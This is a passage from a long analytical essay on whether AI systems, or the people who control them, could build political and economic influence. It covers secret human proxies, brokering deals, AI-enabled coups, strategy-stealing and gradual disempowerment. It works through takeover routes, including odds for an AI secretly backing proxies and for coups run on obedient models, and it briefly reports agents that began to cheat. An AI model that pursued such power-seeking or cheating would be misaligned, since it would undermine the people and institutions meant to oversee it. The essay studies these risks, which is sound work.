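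Anthropic responded that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported that Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that he said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He also distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

Most people would probably accept Amodei's distinction in the case of a car, because the passenger still chooses where to go. The distinction is less clear when the task covers many people who can't opt out. Deciding one benefit claim is a task, but an AI that decides every claim in a country, with no appeal to a person, has a large part of a government's power over poor people, even though it only completes tasks. So a country could end up with AI governing part of its life without anyone having voted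 to hand over control.

The companies in this dispute also sell competing products. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Wide access spreads power among users if they make their own decisions, but if they let their assistants decide, it could concentrate influence in whichever model most of them use.

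### Backing several ambitious people

Even if nobody will appoint an AI to office, it could help a person get there. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could back several human proxies at once, give more help to those who make progress and drop the rest. Unlike the paid helpers on RentAHuman, these proxies would want power for themselves. Lenin and Napoleon each took control of a country, so the essay argues that an AI with their political skill and many more attempts should be able to help somebody do the same.

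The essay grew out of a debate with a friend who thinks there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, bargains disappear quickly because somebody buys them. Similarly, if there were an easy way to gain power, ambitious people would probably have used it already. Rivals, journalists and voters also notice when someone is rising fast, and they adapt and push back without being told to, unlike a computer with a security flaw, which stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it.

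The essay replies that this market often fails in a crisis. Lenin made little progress for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for one. The essay also argues that success in gaining power can't be pure luck, because an open and deliberate desire for power is rare in general but common among dictators.

Even if that reasoning is correct, each proxy may still be very unlikely to succeed. Suppose one adult in 10,000 has this kind of ambition, and that a population of a billion adults produces 20 dictators, half of whom have it. Then ten of the 100,000 ambitious people succeed, or one in 10,000. They are about 10,000 times as likely to succeed as everyone else, but an AI that picked among them at random would need nearly 7,000 proxies for an even chance that at least one became a dictator. The plan depends almost entirely on how much the AI's help improves those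 odds.

Backing more proxies also increases the risk of discovery. Suppose the AI's help gives each proxy a 1% chance of gaining high office, each proxy has a 2% chance of exposing the whole scheme, and all these chances are independent.

| Number of proxies | At least one gains office | Nobody exposes the scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 82% | 8% |
| 40 | 33% | 45% | 15% |
| 200 | 87% | 2% | 2% |

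With these numbers, no portfolio works more than about 15% of the time. Dropping the proxies who fail would probably make exposure more likely, since a disappointed candidate has less reason to keep quiet. Success also creates a problem, because a proxy who wins high office may no longer need the AI. Party donors face the same problem and partly solve it by being useful again at the next election.

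Smaller aims look more likely to succeed. If a company's AI wanted looser planning rules, its owner could openly support fifty candidates for local councils. Many of them might win, and exposure would do little harm because the support was never secret. The owner would gain a modest, familiar kind of influence, and the AI would have only as much as the owner allowed.

One reader of the essay thought that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power, which might spread it more evenly. Another asked what an AI could do with a country while it still needed people to run everything. It would presumably have to govern as human rulers do, by keeping enough of those people willing to cooperate. A third reader imagined a likeable AI that several skilled people trusted. It could help them work together even if they did not trust one another, and their attachment to it might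 lead them to act as its proxies, promoting its interests without being asked. However, the same reader noticed that engineers and security experts seemed unusually resistant to becoming attached to a chatbot.

### Offering people what they want

An AI may not need secret proxies if it can offer people something that already serves their interests. It can then be truthful about the offer, so there is no secret plan for anyone to discover.

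Robert Caro's biography *Master of the Senate* describes how Lyndon Johnson gained influence this way in the 1950s. Johnson led the Democrats in the US Senate, a position with little formal authority. He learned what each senator wanted and arranged deals over things like committee seats. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but took the deals.

Suppose one senator values a new dam at 10 and would lose 2 by voting for a farm bill, while a colleague values the farm bill at 10 and would lose 2 by voting for the dam. If each votes for the other's project and both pass, each senator gains 8, and both owe something to whoever arranged the trade. A group of 100 senators has 4,950 possible pairs, while a million people who use the same AI have about 500 billion, far more than any human broker could consider.

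The broker has to know what people want, and people tell chatbots a lot. In Kirk's trial, participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all the versions, including the cold ones. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen describes games in which 16,000 people had a reason to keep information from an AI partner. AI was better than people at getting them to reveal it.

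An AI could become very popular by giving people what they want today without doing them much good, because people aren't always persuaded by what serves their interests. Health campaigns have told people for decades to exercise more, and most would benefit, but many still prefer to rest because it is comfortable now and the benefits of exercise may be thirty years away. Lying about its benefits would be easier for an AI than providing them, but people who use it every day would probably notice.

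Honest deals can still leave everyone worse off. Suppose an AI offers each of a million people a deal worth $100 to them. Each deal also adds to the AI's influence, and that increase does $300 of harm in total, spread evenly across the million people. Anyone who accepts gains $100 and adds only $0.0003 to their own share of the harm, so accepting is the sensible choice. But if everyone accepts, each person gains $100 and suffers $300 of harm. A person who foresees this and refuses while the others accept is even worse off, because they miss out on the $100 and still suffer almost all of the $300.

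## How do these routes compare with the influence of powerful people?

Lyndon Johnson gained influence by spending years learning what each senator wanted. Rich donors, heads of government, company leaders and media owners use other methods, and all of them run into limits. An AI system that copied their methods would face many of the same limits, plus some that apply only to AI.

### How powerful people get their way

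Elon Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 US presidential election and then gained sweeping authority over the federal government, according to GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*. The money was only about 0.1% of his fortune at the time. But his authority depended on Trump's goodwill. Musk left the government in May 2025, and within days the two men were quarrelling in public.

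Other large donors have got less for their money. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It opposes AI regulation and started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it received no new donations in the last full quarter before the November 2026 elections. Groups that favour AI safety had meanwhile become a major source of campaign money, and many voters wanted more regulation of AI.

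A head of government controls far more money than any donor. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, while Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, puts the combined fortunes of the three richest men in the world at over $1 trillion. But presidents depend on other people to carry out their orders. A LessWrong essay, also called *Extreme power concentration*, points out that rulers have always needed soldiers, who could refuse, and officials, who could deliberately work slowly.

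Company leaders answer to shareholders, at least in theory. IMD's *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?* recalls that the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling asked in 1976 why millions of people hand much of their wealth to managers who have little interest in their welfare. Part of the answer is that executives often own shares too, so they lose money when shareholders do. Shareholders have a much harder time controlling a founder who holds special voting shares.

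The heads of the largest technology companies also have access that money alone rarely buys. Tech Policy Press' *Big Tech's Foreign Policy Takeover* describes several of them as having a status equal to or above that of most heads of state, and notes that dozens of countries have diplomatic missions in Silicon Valley. In September 2026, the heads of AI companies went to a White House lunch and, with Trump, signed a "morally binding" commitment on safety. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish anyone. If Görgen is right, the companies may have gained more from their access to the White House than from Leading the Future's $100 million.

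Media owners reach many people but usually influence each of them only slightly. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns that had Fox News on cable before the 2000 election with towns that didn't. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, which was enough to matter in an election decided by 537 votes in Florida.

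It can be hard to turn one kind of power into another. The LessWrong essay uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. A businessman can fund a politician, but a powerful FBI official may struggle to become rich or famous. An AI that excelled at earning money or persuading people would have the same difficulty gaining control of a government.

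### Whose preferences become policy?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) tried to measure how much influence different groups have on US policy. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, mostly from 1981 to 2002, and recorded whether each change happened within four years. They then estimated the separate effects of middle-income people's views, affluent people's views and the positions of organised interest groups.

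Affluent people and business groups had substantial effects on policy, while middle-income people had almost none. Policy changes happened about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people favoured them, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. The study defined "affluent" as the 90th percentile of income, or about $146,000 a year in 2012, so it provides little evidence about billionaires.

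Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, objects that affluent and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. If they agree on 90 of 100 proposals, only the other ten can show whose views counted, and small errors in measuring opinion can make one group appear to have no influence. Bashir argues that the test can greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. A news article on the dispute, *Study saying America is an oligarchy*, reports that when the two groups disagreed, each got its way about half the time. In a later post on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page called some of the criticism sensible but stood by their central finding.

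The critics have a good case that "oligarchy" is too strong a word, but winning half of all disagreements is still a lot of influence for roughly the richest tenth. The 45% figure may matter more for an AI. Even changes that most affluent people wanted failed more often than not, probably because so many people in American government can block a proposal. Keeping the present rules would therefore be much easier for an AI than changing them.

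Campaigns also have trouble winning votes by spending money. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own to estimate how much campaign contact and advertising change people's choice of candidate in American general elections. Their best estimate for the effect was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes had an effect, but it faded before people voted. Effects were larger in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't just follow their party. Kalla later helped run the eight-week test of a chatbot's hidden arguments.

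Donors may still influence policy without changing many votes. Their money affects who can afford to run, and officials who want more of it have a reason to take their calls. An AI with no money of its own can't give officials that reason. If donors get their influence mainly through access to officials, AI's lead over human canvassers matters less than it seems to, because researchers measured that lead in conversations with strangers.

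### Comparing an AI with people and companies

The table compares three kinds of powerful people and organisations with the most capable AI systems of December 2026.

| | Billionaire | Head of government | Large company | Capable AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Up to hundreds of billions of dollars | A state budget, within legal limits | Up to hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue | None of its own |
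| **Legal standing** | A person's rights | A person's rights and the powers of office | Can own property, make contracts and sue | Somebody's property |
| **Simultaneous contacts** | One conversation, plus staff | One conversation, plus officials | Thousands or more, through staff | Millions, with enough computers |
| **Speed** | Human | Human, with slow procedures | Human, with slow coordination | Can write a page in seconds |
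| **Lifespan** | About 80 years | Often 4 to 10 years in office | Sometimes centuries | No ageing, but developers soon replace most models |
| **Trust** | Depends on reputation | Depends on legitimacy and results | Depends on its brand and the law | Many people take its advice, but few give it final authority |
| **Who can remove them** | Courts can jail them or take their money | Voters, their party, parliament or the army | Shareholders, creditors or regulators | Its developer, its operator or whoever owns its hardware |

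The last row probably matters most, because influence that builds up slowly is worth little if somebody can end it at any time. The holder in an earlier example needed 34 years to go from 1% of all wealth to half. If its yearly chance of being removed were 2%, it would have about a 50% chance of lasting that long; at 10%, it would have about a 3% chance. Starting with 1% is also a generous assumption, since the three richest men together own well under 1% of the world's private wealth.

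Copying protects an AI from accidents, but it doesn't help much when the people who control the computers decide to retire it. A developer can delete every copy it runs, and a copy that someone else has downloaded still needs a computer that someone owns. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

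An owner can also keep the legal right to switch off an AI but lose the practical ability. A bank that runs all its payments through one model can't turn that model off without stopping the payments. A billionaire has no equivalent protection against a court, but needs it less often because the law protects billionaires by default.

AI's largest advantage over powerful people is the number of people it can talk to at once. A prime minister who talks to 30 people a day has about 44,000 conversations in four years. A chatbot with a billion weekly users has about twice that many every minute, even if each user talks to it only once a week. However, the prime minister can choose the subject and talks to ministers and generals, who can act on what they hear. Most chatbot users have little power over anyone else, and they usually choose what to talk about.

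People also trust AI with advice much more readily than with authority. In the trial about charity donations, people rated the AI as more trustworthy than human advisers, but Andon Labs still reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker. A finance director who steals risks prison and the loss of their career and reputation. An AI faces none of these risks, so the people who rely on it need another reason to think it won't misuse its position.

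### Are intelligence and power the same thing?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that being smarter than people would let AI systems overpower them. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may spend a day fetching water, while Bob can have drinks delivered from across the ocean because he benefits from centuries of shared knowledge and can trade with a huge number of people. An AI with human-level intelligence but no place in society would be more like Alice.

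Intelligence doesn't bring people much power within one society either. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and notes that Mensa, an organization for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. The physicist and mathematician John von Neumann joined the Manhattan Project, but building the atomic bomb still took about a hundred thousand people several years.

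Grace's best-known objection is that companies pursue goals that differ from what is good for people, and a large company can do far more than any individual. If that were enough for a takeover, companies should already have taken over. They do seek power and cause problems, but people have mostly kept those problems under control.

The usual reply is that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign. Companies also can't copy their best employees, and their departments often work against each other. A comment on *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* suggests that copies of one AI could probably coordinate much better than different people. Grace anticipates this reply and answers that the argument for AI risk then has to include those differences explicitly. That seems right, and it makes the company analogy less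 reassuring when companies replace their staff with AI.

The English East India Company did take power. It began as a trading business, and by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with its own army. The British government gradually tightened its control over the company and replaced its rule in 1858. So a company with enough soldiers can become a government, but a stronger government may still be able to remove it.

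Grace also questions how much room there is to improve on human performance. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and if one side in a case hires a much better lawyer, the other may simply do the same. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) replies that once computers could do a task at all, they have usually gone on to do it far better than people. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match of the board game Go against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. This may not carry over to politics, because a program can practise Go millions of times and learn at once who won, whereas a politician gets one election every few years.

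Progress since 2022 has weakened some of these objections much more than others. Grace imagined a future in which people mostly wanted systems that turn one thing into another, like text into pictures, and in which AI had little influence on anyone's decisions. But agents now have bank cards and employees, and many people take advice from chatbots. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also weaker, because it concerns one somewhat superhuman mind, and developers can now run thousands of copies of a model together. In an early example, 100 DeepMind agents solved 37 open mathematics problems before they began to cheat.

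The evidence on persuasion is mixed. AI beat the human experts mainly by making more arguments per minute, which suggests there was plenty of room to improve on their speed but perhaps not much to improve on the quality of each argument.

Another of Grace's objections has held up well. She argues that AI agents should be compared with people who have the best AI tools, because those people may do nearly as well as the agents. The debaters and canvassers had no AI help during the tested conversations. A canvasser with a model suggesting each reply might close much of the gap, which would leave less reason to let an AI campaign on its own.

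Grace's point about ownership still holds almost entirely. She expects the money that AI systems earn to go to their human owners, as the law still requires, which leaves the systems with little wealth to build on. The losses in Andon Labs' November test also suggest that being good at mathematics and coding doesn't yet enable AI systems to earn much, as Grace would have predicted.

Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, and that they might take power in the long run if nothing else about their situation changes. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no strong reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

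### When people control the AI

The routes that could help an AI gain influence could also help the people who control it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power in much the same way that a misaligned AI could. For example, military AI systems might obey one leader instead of the law. Developers could also train systems to be secretly loyal to someone, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

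A conventional coup needs many people, any of whom might refuse. Suppose a plan requires 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI systems replace all but five of the officers, that chance rises to about 77%.

This calculation assumes that the AI systems always obey. Thousands of soldiers would each decide whether to refuse an order, but copies of one model don't decide independently, so a single training decision could determine how nearly all of them respond. If developers had trained the model to refuse illegal orders, the whole plan would probably fail. If they had trained it to obey the president in all cases, hardly any copy would object.

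Cotra (2026) worries in *Could a company overpower nations?* about how powerful the leading AI company could become. The top companies are only a few months apart, but if AI greatly accelerates AI research, that lead could become an enormous gap in ability. Police and armies might then depend on one company's model to protect them from that same model. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would have to check that the companies comply.

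One reader of Cotra's essay thought governments would be more likely to take control of the AI companies. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, also expects governments to matter more. He estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only a company leader make up about 8 of the 23 percentage points, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of the risk involves a head of government, such as one who works with a leading AI company.

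These numbers are rough. Torges combined gut estimates with a simple model that also relies on gut estimates. He gave each route a wide range, such as 2–10% for the one in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and added up the middles of those ranges. He also assumed a 70% chance that one country could gain enough of an advantage to dominate the rest. Halving that chance would roughly halve most of his other estimates.

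Torges's 23% figure can't show whether people or AI systems are more likely to end up with the power, because he assumes that the AI is obedient. He also leaves out cases where power becomes concentrated without anyone deliberately seizing it.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks a rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by force. He would rather focus on the dangers of poorly controlled military AI today. His doubts apply less to a president who uses AI to seize power, because a president already commands an army.

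### What elites might do with cheaper persuasion

Powerful people could also use AI to change what the public wants, without breaking any law. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. The elite knows which policy it wants now but may want the opposite later.

Suppose it costs k × x² to change support for a policy by x, and getting the right policy is worth H. The elite will then pay to move support by at most

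Δ = √(H/k)

With H at 1 and k at 25, Δ is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Suppose a government favours a trade deal that 65% of the public supports, is equally likely to want or oppose the deal next year, and cares as much about next year as about this one. Although it already has a majority, its best move is to reduce support for the deal to 60% now, so that it can change course more easily later.

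In Kunievsky's model, a single elite always moves opinion towards an even split or leaves it alone, and cheaper persuasion makes opinion move faster. For example, if support starts at 80%, reducing it isn't worth the cost to the government. If AI makes persuasion five times cheaper, the government would bring support down to 70%.

The result changes if an opposing elite will be in charge next year, because it could easily win over an evenly split public. The present government may then prefer to raise support to 50% plus Δ, where a reversal would cost its rival more than it is worth. With the numbers above, that level is 70%. It rises to 90% if persuasion becomes four times cheaper, and no level is safe if persuasion becomes more than 6.25 times cheaper. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations with two elites, very cheap persuasion also pulls opinion towards an even split.

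The model shows what elites would have reason to do if persuasion worked well, and it assumes that opinion stays where they put it. Persuasion fades, so real elites would have to keep paying to hold opinion in place. They would also have to get people's attention. Citizens could use AI too. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that they could use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against the politicians' own past statements.

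An AI could take the role of the elite, but it might behave differently if its aim never changed. The AI adviser that always wanted fewer cars in the town centre would not need a divided public. With no rival, it would raise support to a bare majority and then stop trying to persuade people.

### Would owners take most of the influence first?

For now, the people who own and control AI systems are likely to get most of the influence that AI makes possible, because they receive the profits, give the instructions and can switch the systems off. The LessWrong essay adds that wages make up about 55% of economic output, and that if AI replaces workers, some of that income will go to owners of capital, a much smaller group. If wages' share fell by ten percentage points, about $12 trillion a year would move from workers to owners at the current size of the world economy. It would make little difference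 to the workers whether AI developers, chip makers or other companies got most of it.

However, owners don't always keep control of what they own, a problem Jensen and Meckling studied. A founder who reads the accounts every week might notice an AI manager pursuing its own aim, but ten million people who each own a few shares through a pension fund probably wouldn't. Companies often give human executives shares to address this problem, but that wouldn't work with an AI that can't own shares and may not care about money.

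Competition could weaken even careful owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that decision-makers at every level will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. A chief executive who checks every AI decision will be slower than a rival who checks none. After a few years, the owners of the surviving companies might all know very little about how their businesses work.

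Those owners would still receive and spend dividends, so they would keep a great deal of flexible influence. They would lose it only if they also let AI decide what to do with the money, or if the state stopped protecting their property. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care about its citizens. That could affect owners too, since most of them are citizens who rely on its courts.

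Someone who used AI to seize a country would take a larger risk. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a person would have to trust the AI systems to carry out the seizure and couldn't easily use people to control those systems. If the systems turned out to have aims of their own, the new ruler would already have removed the generals and officials who might have stopped them.

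## Could the rest of society match or stop it?

An AI that tries to gain influence by ordinary means competes with billions of people who can use the same means and who start with nearly all the world's money, land and legal authority. Paul Christiano's 2019 strategy-stealing assumption builds on this. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence, people with equal resources can do to gain about as much flexible influence. If the assumption is right, an AI that starts with a small share of the world's influence should still have a small share at the end.

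### Copying the AI's strategy

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could then make any opening move, pretend to be the second player and use the same strategy. They can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

Competitors for influence don't take turns, so Christiano relies on a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, about contests in which many players divide a fixed total. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and people hold 99%. People form 99 groups with 1% each, and every group uses the AI's strategy for its own ends. The AI then has no advantage over any group, so it can expect 1% of the influence at the end, and people together can expect 99%.

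That is only an average, and in a contest with a single winner, a 1% share would mean a 1% chance of getting everything. The total may not be fixed either, because contestants may be able to destroy things. A contestant that can do so may win concessions by threatening to, which would suit an AI that doesn't care about what it destroys.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and several of them concern earning, persuading and coordinating. People can copy an AI's business strategy only if they have AI that is equally good at serving them, so he regards solving alignment as critical. A family that wants a good life for its grandchildren also can't give its AI adviser a score as simple as a bank balance, which an AI that wants money can check every evening.

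People also have other uses for money. In Christiano's saving example, an AI with 1% of all resources spends everything on influencing the future, while people spend only a tenth of their 99%. The AI's share of the future is then

1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

He calls this a one-time advantage, because the money people do set aside can grow as fast as the AI's. But if people also spend more of their returns every year, the gap compounds. In each of these illustrative cases, the AI starts with 1%.

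| What people do | AI's eventual share |
|---|---|
| Compete as well as the AI | 1% |
| Waste half their resources once, in quarrels with one another | 2% |
| Set aside only a tenth of their resources for the future | 9% |
| Let their wealth grow at 3% a year against the AI's 5%, for 100 years | 6% |
| Do the same for 300 years | 76% |

So fairly poor coordination would do people little harm, as long as the losses don't recur every year. Giving their resources away would do more harm, and Christiano worries that some people will hand what they own to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. If ten of the 99 groups stopped competing, the AI's share would rise from 1% to 1.1%, but it would rise to 11% if they gave the AI everything they owned.

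Persuasion is harder to copy, because an AI can try to change what people want, and people can't do quite the same to an AI. This difference probably favours people at present. Reporters persuaded an AI running a vending machine to give away its stock, and developers can retrain a model, which they can't do to a person. The AI would gain the advantage if its developers could no longer change it.

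Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has debated alignment with Christiano for years, doubts that people could steal a strategy they don't understand. Suppose a family's AI adviser finds an investment that will pay off in fifty years, but the family thinks it is foolish. If the adviser defers to them, they fall behind an unaligned AI that makes the investment. If it invests anyway, they have lost control of their money. Christiano replies that people can give the AI a broader goal, such as making money while keeping them in charge of it, and let it work out how. He accepts, though, that users may not be able to tell whether they are still in charge, so they would have to trust the AI's judgement on that too. Dai also thinks that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

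People don't have to match the AI if they can change the rules. Christiano points out that a majority could agree to shut unaligned systems down. The majority could also tax them. If the AI's wealth grew at 5% and everyone else's at 3%, a 40% tax on the AI's returns would close the gap. The government wouldn't need to know which companies an AI secretly controlled, because it could tax every company and share the revenue among people.

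An AI with 1% of resources can't copy a strategy that requires a majority, but neither can a careful minority of people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that mostly criticises the gradual disempowerment argument, notes that people who see a danger coming might protect their own share of wealth by copying good strategies and still be outvoted on collective decisions.

### Losing influence without a rival

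In their argument for gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues explain how a majority could lose its power, or stop using it, without any AI trying to take it. *Position*, the version for a 2025 machine-learning conference, distinguishes two ways people keep institutions serving them. People have explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and they also have influence because institutions can't work without them. A factory stops if its workers stay at home, and soldiers who are treated badly may refuse to fight. If AI did this work, people could keep every vote they have now and still lose much of their influence.

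The losses could begin in the economy. Companies replace staff with AI to keep up with cheaper rivals. Wages shrink as a share of income, so ordinary customers matter less to producers.

If AI replaces many workers, the government collects less tax from wages and more from AI profits. It then has more reason to worry about AI companies moving abroad than about workers going on strike. The companies also have more money, and they use it to lobby for rules that make it easier to replace staff.

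AI systems also produce a growing share of the news, stories and arguments that people use to decide whether AI's growing influence is acceptable. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that cultures have always had to keep people alive and productive, since a society that didn't would not last, and that this limit disappears once AI does the work. If people come to see human decision-makers as slow and unreliable, they will prefer companies with fewer of them, and companies will cut more staff.

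David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that if a basic income were most people's only income, he expects many would feel forced to become full-time activists, because the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give their group more. They might also have to answer the claim that the resources supporting one person could run millions of more sympathetic virtual beings.

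How far the losses go depends on how strongly each one causes the next. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence out of 100, and every lost point leads to the loss of k more. If k is below 1, the total is

10 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 10 ÷ (1 − k)

People lose 20 points in total if k is 0.5, and all 100 if k is 0.9. Nobody knows the value of k, and it could be much higher in a country with weak courts than in one with strong courts.

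*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions could remove people for reasons that look sensible each time. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of mental work.) For example, a benefits office might pay $15 per claim for a human check and lose $500 on each wrong decision. If the AI gets one claim in 20 wrong and the checker catches every mistake, the check saves an average of $25 per claim, more than it costs. If the AI improves to one mistake in 50, the check saves only $10, and a manager with a tight budget will drop it.

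The manager's sums are correct, but they leave out what happens when the last experienced checkers retire. Nobody in the office can then judge a disputed claim without asking the AI, so appeals go back to the same model. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that better oversight procedures probably would not solve the problem, because institutions would treat those as expensive delays too. It also argues that the loss becomes irreversible when people can no longer contest decisions.

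Keeping a person in every team might not prevent this either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use chatbots, stresses that deferring to an AI isn't bad in itself. A patient who follows good medical advice gets what they wanted. Deferring becomes a problem when it leaves people with a distorted view of reality, or with value judgements that aren't really their own. If teams of such people and their AI systems work faster than people without AI, they could win most of the business even as their work reflects human values less and less.

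### Would owners and leaders let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that this would not make humanity poor. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do, developers can keep making copies until those wages barely cover the cost of computing. Governments could also tax the wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

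The essay makes a similar point about culture. AI may write most songs, but people with money decide which ones to pay for. Someone who falls for harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who do well.

The essay also questions whether the heads of a few governments and AI companies would lose power by accident, since they could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading and would be few enough to make a deal. It therefore expects power to end up with a small group of people, and guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than such a concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

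In a reply to the essay, Kulveit argues that owning something on paper may not mean much, because shares and tax payments are worth having only while the state enforces the rules behind them. For example, officials have collected customs duties in the English king's name since about the 13th century, and the tax office still has "His Majesty's" in its name. Early kings had a great deal of say over the money, but today's king has almost none.

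The state already protects wages and savings, but people would depend on it more if they lived entirely on investments or a basic income. Someone who loses their savings today can still go to work, and these people would not have that option if they lost their income.

Kulveit also thinks the essay treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He gives the example of anonymous accounts in India and Pakistan that influence what Elon Musk thinks about American politics, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. The essay's defender answers that people would own the AI systems producing culture, so they could control what those systems produce. That seems right for a media company with one attentive owner, but less so for one owned by millions of people with a few shares each.

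If a government AI serves the state as a whole, Kulveit expects officials to end up approving whatever it recommends. If it instead serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. The essay's defender asks why officials wouldn't notice this and change the system's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't also pursue the state's formal duty to protect its people.

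One reader rejected Kulveit's comparison with kings, because English kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and a later revolt drove out James II. The same reader thought that ideas had mattered too, though less than the threat of revolution. French aristocrats read Voltaire, who mocked them, because they couldn't find anyone equally witty on their own side. AI could remove that imbalance. If 1% of the world's AI systems were enough to write arguments for human control as engaging as anything the other 99% produced, people could still choose the side they preferred.

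The essay also tries to make the best case for the opposing view. In that story, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, using AI systems that don't seek power but have aims of their own. To keep up, people have to use systems that give their users a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of the value they create to those aims. People adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable, and anyone who warns against it sounds like a political enemy. The essay finds the story coherent but unlikely, partly because big cultural changes often happen as older generations die, and people in this future may live much longer.

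Neither side has much direct evidence, since no country has yet run mostly on AI labour. Both expect most people to lose influence if their work stops mattering and nobody acts to prevent it. They disagree mainly about whether the last few hundred owners and leaders would lose theirs too. Whichever side is right, a worker such as a laid-off bookkeeper would probably have little influence.

### Would people fight back?

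In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the losses worse but none that slows them down. In the formula above, strikes, boycotts and lawsuits would reduce k. If they reduced it from 0.9 to 0.6, people would lose 25 points instead of 100.

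Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, so the objection is partly unfair. They think resistance may fail because people would try to protect their jobs through politics while companies used their growing wealth to change politics. Jedlička is more convincing about timing. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people might turn against AI long before it takes their jobs, because they expect it to.

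Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", a sudden change in society set off by the expectation of very advanced AI. It wouldn't necessarily help people keep control. A frightened public might elect a government that bans some uses of AI, or one that takes over the AI companies and keeps their best models for itself. The objection therefore gives more reason to doubt the forecast of a smooth decline than to expect a good result.

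In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) gives a different reason to doubt a sudden takeover: current agents are far more capable than they are reliable. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, began in a few Phoenix suburbs with new roads and sunny weather. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg expects other kinds of AI to become reliable in a similar way, after people rebuild their work around what AI can do. A hospital might rewrite its procedures so an agent can follow them, and later find that its staff can't easily work without the agent.

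### Does a smaller share have to be a loss?

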